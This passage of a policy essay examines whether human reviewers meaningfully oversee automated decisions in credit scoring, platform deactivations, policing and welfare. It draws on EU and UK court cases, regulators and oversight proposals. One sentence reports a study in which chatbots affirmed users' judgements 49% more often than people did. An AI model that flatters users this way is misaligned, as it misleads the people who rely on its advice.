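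A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), made the protection more useful. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

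An explanation like this could reveal a mistyped income or a penalty for career breaks that a loan officer missed. But the right to one comes from a GDPR provision on automated decisions, so a bank may still avoid giving one if it can show that its officers decide independently.

### Uber's reviewers

The dispute between Uber and its drivers in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters, dealt with the quality of human review. After software flagged several drivers, Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, so they could no longer earn money through the app. Uber said a specialised team investigated flagged drivers, and two of its members had to agree before the company deactivated anyone permanently.

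The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, concluding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. For instance, Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers first.

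Both courts considered much the same procedure, but the District Court accepted Uber's description of it, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the reviewers had contributed. This difference matters to anyone in the loan applicant's position, because only the company knows what its reviewers did. She would almost always lose if she had to prove that an officer clicked "approve" without reading, whereas missing records count against the bank if it has to prove that the officer considered the case. The Court of Appeal's ruling also suggests that a second reviewer adds little if neither reviewer knows enough to disagree with the software.

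The drivers won a right to information about how Uber had reached the decisions, but not the return of their accounts. Uber was slow to provide the information, and a court later ordered it to pay penalties for failing to comply.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, traces the case to a human rights association's 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The Dutch authority examined temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the conduct occurred between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful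 automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR and of Article 13, which covers what companies must tell people about the use of their data.

The authority that imposed the fine found what CNIL describes as a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have to decide whether a reviewer who approves everything would have satisfied Article 22. The 2023 judgment is the better guide to that question. The fine shows that a company can risk a very large penalty by leaving people out altogether. In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), Bas Hennis of the training firm Future Prep calls it the second largest GDPR fine in the EU, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. A company could respond by giving reviewers real power, or by hiring a few people to approve cases without examining them.

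Hennis argues that the AI Act's division between provider and deployer does not matter under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the duty falls on whichever organisation decides about the person. A bank can make its supplier responsible for testing and documentation by contract, but it cannot outsource its judgement about an applicant. This is sound advice for the bank, but after SCHUFA the supplier of a score may be making its own decision, so both companies could owe duties to the same applicant.

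Hennis also proposes that reviewers should depart from the system's output often enough to prove that they can. This test could mislead a regulator, because the bail records showed that judges who overrode an algorithm well did so about as often as judges who overrode it badly. The Court of Appeal asked what the reviewers knew and whether they had heard from the driver, which are harder questions to satisfy by meeting a quota of overrides.

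Uber is appealing against the fine and considers the amount disproportionate. It says that people are involved in these decisions today and that drivers can challenge them. The Dutch authority says the violations have stopped. The fine goes to the Dutch state, so drivers would have to claim compensation separately for income they lost up to eight years ago.

### Why so few cases reach a British court

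*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, looks beyond individual cases. The committee, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, began its inquiry in July 2025, received over 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, who wrote the criticism of the AI Act's enforcement cited earlier with Nathalie Smuha.

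Ellen Lefley, of the law reform organisation JUSTICE, told the committee in December 2025 that people have a right to information about a decision if it was automated, but no equivalent right if AI was only part of a process that included a human (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Adding a human overseer can therefore make it harder for an applicant to discover that AI influenced the decision. General data protection law still requires organisations to tell people how they use personal data, but the barrister Louise Hooper told the committee that this duty depends on the type of data in the system, not on whether the organisation uses an algorithm.

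Lefley gave the example of software that police use to search stored images for a suspect's face. She said that algorithms the police had used for over a year were 100 times more inaccurate for Black women than for white women, according to evidence the Home Office had just released. The police do not have to tell an arrested person that they used such a search, so a British suspect in Williams's position might never find out unless a detective happened to mention it.

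People who do find out still need the means to sue. Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, takes time and costs money, and is not available against a private bank. Lefley could point to only one case about police use of facial recognition, and said this was because judicial review is so inaccessible, not because police rarely use the technology.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the force relied partly on human oversight to guard against bias in its facial recognition software. Officers checked each match before approaching anyone. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that this check did not fulfil the force's duty under equality law, because the force had never properly investigated whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges also observed that people make mistakes when identifying faces. Ed Bridges, who sued after cameras scanned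 his face, obtained declarations that the police had acted unlawfully, but no damages. The ruling supports the view that checking individual matches cannot replace testing the system as a whole.

Public bodies tend to try AI first on people with little power, such as benefit claimants. Because these people are less able to complain, Hooper suggested starting instead with commercial litigants and people who avoid tax, who can afford lawyers and will object if a system treats them badly. Such a trial would expose more errors, but not those that affect only benefit claimants, so public bodies would still have to test for those separately.

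### The committee's findings on human oversight

The committee found in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make human involvement meaningful. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that, under the committee's standard, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

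The committee's standard is demanding, since people in the experiments readily deferred to an answer they had already seen. A reviewer who sees the score first and has two minutes per file could hardly meet it. The ICO or a court could at least ask whether the reviewer had access to evidence other than the score and examined it before deciding.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and not best placed to identify risks. UK law applies mainly when an organisation deploys a system, and regulators cannot test a system before release or block it. Hooper had warned that insurers in the United States were asking to exclude AI risks from their policies. If an uninsured developer shifts the risk to a public body by contract, the taxpayer pays.

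The court cases support this conclusion only in part. SCHUFA knew how it calculated its scores and the lender did not, so it made sense to give SCHUFA duties. But Uber developed and used its own software. In Detroit the investigators received a clear warning about what a match could prove, and in the Netherlands the state wrote the repayment rules that caused most of the harm. Stricter duties for developers would have changed little for the Uber drivers, for Williams or for most of the Dutch parents, because much of the harm came from deployers' decisions that no supplier controlled.

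The committee wants an AI Bill that obliges everyone in the supply chain, including deployers, to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, according to their role and how serious the risk is. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations among the committee's 59 findings. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the law would ban some uses outright, such as inferring people's emotions. A single independent regulator would set codes of practice, receive complaints and punish violations.

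Organisations would also have to disclose when they use a system that can significantly affect people, and explain what they use it for. This would close the gap that Lefley described, because the duty would apply whether or not a human took part. The committee also wants clearer law and stronger safeguards for automated decisions in the UK GDPR. Some of this would not need a new Act. A minister already has the power to define meaningful human involvement, and could use it to exclude cases in which the reviewer saw only the score.

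The government had two months to respond, until mid-November 2026. It made no commitments by that deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group, which gave evidence to the inquiry, has since joined other organisations in writing to the Prime Minister and the Minister for AI. In July 2024 an earlier government under the same party promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but did not introduce a dedicated AI Bill.

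## Proposals to strengthen the duty or move it to institutions

The British committee would keep human reviewers but put most of the burden on organisations and a regulator. Other proposals range from giving the loan officer more time to banning the bank from using the system. The closer a proposal is to a ban, the less it relies on the officer noticing a wrong score.

### Better conditions for the overseer

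The most modest proposals leave the loan officer's task as it is and improve the conditions in which she does it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which is not legally binding, recommends that employers give overseers stable contracts, fair pay, enough time for each case and protection from reprisals when they override the system. It also recommends that training include examples of the system's failures and, where it matters, explain which kind of mistake does more harm, and that providers design screens that encourage people to think. The EDPS sees clear advantages in models whose logic people can follow, such as decision trees.

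Poland's employment offices show why working conditions matter to oversight. Staff there changed fewer than one in 100 of the software's profiles. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A better interface would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

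Performance targets can have the same effect as a prohibition. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

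The evidence for particular measures is uneven. The EDPS cites research on industrial process control which suggests that people rely less blindly on a system if they experience its failures during training. It also cites a 2010 laboratory experiment by Schikora as evidence for the benefits of a second reviewer. But that experiment was a bribery game in which people behaved more corruptly when they had to decide in pairs, and it did not measure whether two people catch more errors than one. The EDPS suggests making a second opinion more independent by having both reviewers decide without knowing each other's view.

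Airport security offers a more promising model. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners immediately whether they spotted them. A bank could mix invented loan applications, for which it knows the right answer, with real ones. The loan officer would get feedback she otherwise rarely receives, and errors would be frequent enough that she kept looking for them. But she might get better at spotting only the kinds of error the bank thought to plant.

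The bank would pay for all these improvements, but applicants would get much of the benefit. The EDPS also sets no minimum, so a bank that adopted half of its recommendations could claim to take oversight seriously, and nobody could show that it had done too little.

### Tests of whether oversight works

A regulator could instead demand proof that overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking an organisation's compliance with Article 14. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that the overseer is adequately trained and that the system has a stop button. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

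The EDPS (2026) released a self-assessment checklist in May. An organisation uses it to confirm, among other things, that it has documented who is responsible for oversight and that it requires training that covers automation bias and includes exercises based on known failures. These requirements are sensible, but a bank could tick every box while its loan officers missed most of the wrong scores. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial still followed flawed advice after 20 hours of AI training.

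While the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter argued in The Parliament Magazine that providers should have to run randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. In Walter's view, nobody should use a system in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases. The final Act does not require such trials.

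A useful test would need to be fairly large. If loan officers really catch 60% of wrong scores, a test with 50 planted errors would usually give a result between 46% and 74%. Narrowing this to five points either way would take about 370 errors. Waiting for errors to occur naturally would take much longer. At an error rate of 2%, the bank would need 2,500 files to find 50 errors, and experts would first have to identify them. The bank could save time by planting errors in a third of the test files, but officers would then become more suspicious than they are at work.

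Where the test takes place matters as much as its size. A test the provider runs before sale can show whether people are able to oversee the system under good conditions, but not whether the bank's staff do so with their usual workload and targets. The bank would have to test that itself. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III also assess their own compliance, so they would design the test they had to pass.

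Langer and colleagues warn that empirical tests need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that the results may not apply to other workplaces. Organisations might have to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test if the checklist results are not clear enough. This would save money, but a bank whose paperwork is perfect would pass the checklist and never be tested, even if its officers were careless. An authority could avoid this by also testing some organisations at random.

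Even a good test requires agreement on the right answer. It is easy to agree that an income was mistyped but not that a decision was unfair, because no system can satisfy all the available definitions of fairness at once, as Langer and colleagues note.

### The European standard for human oversight

Technical standards will heavily influence what companies do in practice. Under the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This presumption applies once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

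Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards on oversight to refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with findings on all the relevant biases, including algorithm aversion, and legislators wouldn't need to amend the Act whenever the research changed. Laux and Ruschemeier consider empirical tests of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but expect European legislators and standards bodies to find them too costly. They mention a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified as an alternative.

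They acknowledge that industry interests may capture standard-writing. Another difficulty is that findings on oversight often conflict. Explanations, for example, have made people more accurate in some experiments and more willing to accept wrong advice in others, so a provider could cite whichever results suited its product.

A European draft standard on human oversight, published in English by the German standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the final standard requires providers to run a serious test, it will demand much more than a printed warning. How serious the test is will depend on whether it uses people like the bank's loan officers and on what result counts as failure. Other clauses deal with overload, reaction times and the independence of people who review biometric matches.

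According to DIN, the public consultation on this draft closed on 7 October 2026, less than 14 months before the oversight duties for lending and hiring begin. Work on the other standards has also been slow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that the drafts on bias and data quality had not yet reached public consultation. According to Digital Policy Alert, a standard on quality management became the first to gain harmonised status on 14 October, but well-managed procedures don't show that anyone catches a wrong score. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers companies a non-binding guide to human oversight.

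The standards bodies are trying to make up for delays. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they may skip the formal vote on a draft if the consultation has a positive outcome, and leave any comments for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the responsible committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus. If the oversight draft takes this route, a psychologist's September criticism of its test for automation bias may not lead to changes until the second edition.

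The European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, has pointed out that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies in detail and verify each standard before publishing a reference to it. A weak standard could do more harm than having no standard, because a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply with the law.

The Commission is also preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under a draft of these guidelines, a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer who cannot overturn the output. This would narrow the exemption in Article 6(3), though a provider might still qualify for it by adding a reviewer who can overturn outputs but never does.

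### Distrust and penalties

A loan officer may be able to catch errors and still have no reason to go against her employer. In 2023, Johann Laux proposed addressing this problem through "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which institutions earn trust by planning for possible abuses of power.

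The EDPS summarises Laux's six principles. An organisation would have to justify its use of a system in a detailed report. Supervisors would serve limited terms or rotate, decide together, and have narrow mandates so that no single body became too powerful. Affected people could challenge the organisation in court. The organisation would also have to disclose how its oversight works and how well it performed in tests.

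Rotation could stop an overseer from growing too close to the provider or to the managers who bought the system. But a replacement loan officer would have the same employer and targets. The EDPS warns that the approach might fail where the organisation's own norms are biased. This seems a real danger for banks and employers, since most professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed saw their role as representing the company. Outside reviewers would be more independent but would know less about the customers. Laux describes the principles as a general scaffolding for local arrangements and does not promise that they will eliminate the risks of AI systems.

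Financial penalties might also motivate companies to provide good overseers. Bauer models a provider that promises to pay its client a penalty if its service fails. Clients can't see whether capable people oversee an AI system, but a provider without such people could not afford to make the promise, so clients could infer from it that the provider has them. A computer has checked the core of the mathematics. The economic conclusions are less well supported, because courts would have to accept that these penalties protect a legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no court that has done so. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also chose the model's main values to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from data.

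Even if courts accepted the idea, the payment would go to the client, not the person wrongly refused a loan. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, would not help that person either, because they cover death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination or a lost opportunity.

### Colleagues, developers and applicants

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people. Professionals develop much of their expertise by working with others, so an overseer's competence depends partly on the people she works with. Banks considers the overseer's relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and affected people. A law that focuses on an individual overseer at a screen overlooks these relationships.

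AI can weaken the ties between colleagues. A loan officer with a precise-looking score may no longer ask a colleague about a strange application. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. The study was about chatbots, so it has limited relevance to credit scores, but a bank might well give its staff a chatbot to discuss difficult cases.

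Contact between reviewers and developers could help correct recurring faults. If the loan officer notices that the system misreads part-time income, she can override it in each file, or she can help the developers change the data and the model. That change would also protect applicants whose files go to less attentive officers.

Evidence from Allegheny County gives some support to the relational account, because the call workers who caught many of the tool's errors also discussed the scores with one another. But the study of those errors did not test whether these discussions helped the workers catch them. Close colleagues can also reinforce a prejudice they share. It is easier for a law to require meetings and reporting channels than to require people to learn from them.

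Affected people know things about their own cases that colleagues and developers can't supply. The EDPS recommends surveys, clear ways to appeal, and anonymous channels for reporting errors and bias. Organisations might discover a mistyped income from a single complaint, or a faulty model from a hundred similar ones. However, they will hear least from people who don't know that a system assessed them.

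### Green's two stages of approval

In the first of two stages that Green proposes, a government agency must justify its use of an algorithm in writing and may not assume that human oversight is enough to permit it. The agency may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, no matter how accurate the algorithm is or how good its overseers are. Whether it may use any other algorithm depends on how much the decision requires human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

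| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair for the particular task, and if its code, training data and development are transparent. The higher the stakes, the more evidence the agency needs. Predicting who will repay a small standard loan might belong on the left of the table, while deciding whether an asylum seeker's story is credible might belong on the right.

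Green thinks too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. This fits the finding that people with AI often do worse than a good AI alone. He would reserve human effort for decisions that need it, whereas the AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing this first in experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then in laboratory studies with the professionals who will use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. These tests resemble those Walter proposed, but the agency that wants to use the algorithm would bear the burden of proof.

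In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report to the City Council on the uses and effects of a surveillance technology. The council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency announces a planned rule, collects comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them.

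A dispute in Arkansas shows what such a procedure can achieve. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the system because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice. The claimants did not have to prove that any nurse had made a mistake in their case.

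Green's approach would also make it harder for senior officials to blame their staff when a system caused harm, if those officials had signed a public report claiming that the staff could oversee it. Green adds that better human oversight would not solve this problem by itself, because effective overseers would make an unjust system look more acceptable.

Democratic approval may not protect fundamental rights, which are supposed to protect people even from a majority. Voters may readily approve a harsh system for benefit claimants or asylum seekers. The Dutch parliament's own inquiry into the childcare benefits affair blamed parliament, among other institutions. Green's proposed ban on algorithms that violate fundamental rights is meant to rule out such systems, but someone independent of the majority has to enforce it.

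The proposal also covers only government. A private bank's scoring system would not go to a city council for a vote, but a financial regulator could review the bank's justification. This would resemble the approval that the British committee wants for systems with a high risk of harming human rights.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act contains a much weaker version of Green's first stage. It requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system listed in Annex III will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, banks that assess people's creditworthiness, and companies that use AI to assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to choose whom to hire is generally exempt, although Annex III also lists hiring as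 a high-risk use.

The bank in the loan example must therefore describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe its human oversight and say what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Like the oversight duties, this duty begins in December 2027.

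Article 27 requires the bank to describe its oversight but not to prove that it works. The authority receives the results, but the bank can start without its approval. The bank does not have to consult applicants, and in similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, including one carried out by the provider. Public authorities must publish a summary of their findings in the EU database, but private banks do not have to. These gaps help explain why Smuha and Yeung expect a box-ticking exercise.

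*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a more demanding assessment method for research projects that apply for EU funding. It has one questionnaire for the researchers and another for ethics reviewers, so someone outside the project examines the assessment. The method is expert advice, not official guidance. Researchers who want a grant also have a stronger reason to satisfy a reviewer than a bank does when it only has to notify an authority.

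### Audits of whole groups

An audit can find unequal selection rates that a loan officer cannot see in single files, and it does not rely on anyone's attention when each decision is made. The EDPS wants regular external audits that also examine how overseers work, including how much they depend on the system and whether their employer encourages them to challenge it.

When an organisation makes too many decisions to review them all, the EDPS suggests checking a sample, with extra attention to risky or doubtful cases. Sampling can reveal a fault in the system but does little to protect individuals directly. If the system wrongly harms 200 people in 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 5% will include about ten of them. The other 190 or so benefit only if the organisation looks for similar cases after finding the fault.

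Auditors also need data about the groups they compare. A bank usually knows its applicants' gender, but data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, religion or health. The original AI Act made a limited exception for providers of high-risk systems that need such data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus has extended the legal basis for some of this work. Someone still has to collect the data, and applicants may reasonably hesitate to tell a bank their ethnicity.

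Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires.

The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An employer can therefore argue that a manager makes the real decision and that no audit is necessary. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same weakness.

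### Bans on particular uses

A ban is the strongest proposal because it does not depend on an overseer, an auditor or an approving body to make a harmful use safe. Sixty-two civil society organisations asked for bans before the Commission published its draft AI Act in 2021. They were concerned about uses such as biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing and risk assessment in criminal justice. Green notes that the draft instead classified most of these uses as high-risk, which permits them under conditions that include human oversight.

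The final Act prohibits some uses, including some kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition at work and in education. Two further bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Human oversight would be little use against such systems, since the person operating the system may well be the one who wants the images.

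Bans have to define what they prohibit, and the definitions can reopen the old loopholes. The Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. But it allows software that supports a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Langer and colleagues point out a similar problem with emotion recognition. Systems are prohibited from inferring sadness but allowed to infer fatigue, which can be a symptom of depression.

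Organisations can also get around a ban. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, whose cities had barred the police from using facial recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A ban on using the software protects people only if it also covers results obtained from someone else, such as the state police match that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit.

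### Whether institutional controls have better evidence

Institutional controls have two advantages that do not depend on experimental results. An institution that decides not to use a faulty system protects everyone the system would have assessed, including people who would never have complained. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a council voted or a company published an audit than whether a loan officer thought about a file.

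Researchers have tested individual oversight far more thoroughly than approval procedures or impact assessments, so institutional controls may look better partly because fewer people have looked for their failures. The statistical case for group-level audits is strong, but the New York law shows that requiring audits may not produce many. Comparing American and European toy recalls gives only weak support to independent testing before sale. The randomised trials in child welfare tested whether a risk score helped, not whether public approval led agencies to choose better scores.

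Institutional oversight can also exist in name only. In 2020 the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades after the pandemic stopped exams, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group with expertise that a loan officer might lack. But the EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm, so it had no more authority than a loan officer whose overrides the bank ignores. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, Ofqual asked it to accept a non-disclosure agreement.

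The people who approve a system may have the same incentives as those who oversee it. An agency head who expects the system to save money has a reason to believe the provider's figures, and a councillor with little time to read a long report may defer to the experts who wrote it. In Australia, the ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, but the scheme ran until 2019. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the investigation.

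Green could reply that an agency should not use an algorithm if it cannot show a benefit. This is persuasive if the existing way of deciding is acceptable, but less so if people already decide badly, because rejecting a useful algorithm also harms someone. In the mid-Atlantic city, 90% of the judges decided worse than an algorithm. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform the process in other ways.

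Governments could test an institutional control, such as an approval requirement for public agencies, by introducing it in stages and choosing at random which agencies start first. Researchers could then compare wrongful decisions in the early and late groups. Experts would have to reassess a sample of cases from each group, because agencies with better controls might discover and report more of their mistakes.

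Even a well-tested system will score applicants whose circumstances nobody anticipated. A regulator can approve the bank's scoring model, and an auditor can confirm that it treats women and men alike, but neither will read an applicant's letter explaining why she missed three payments.
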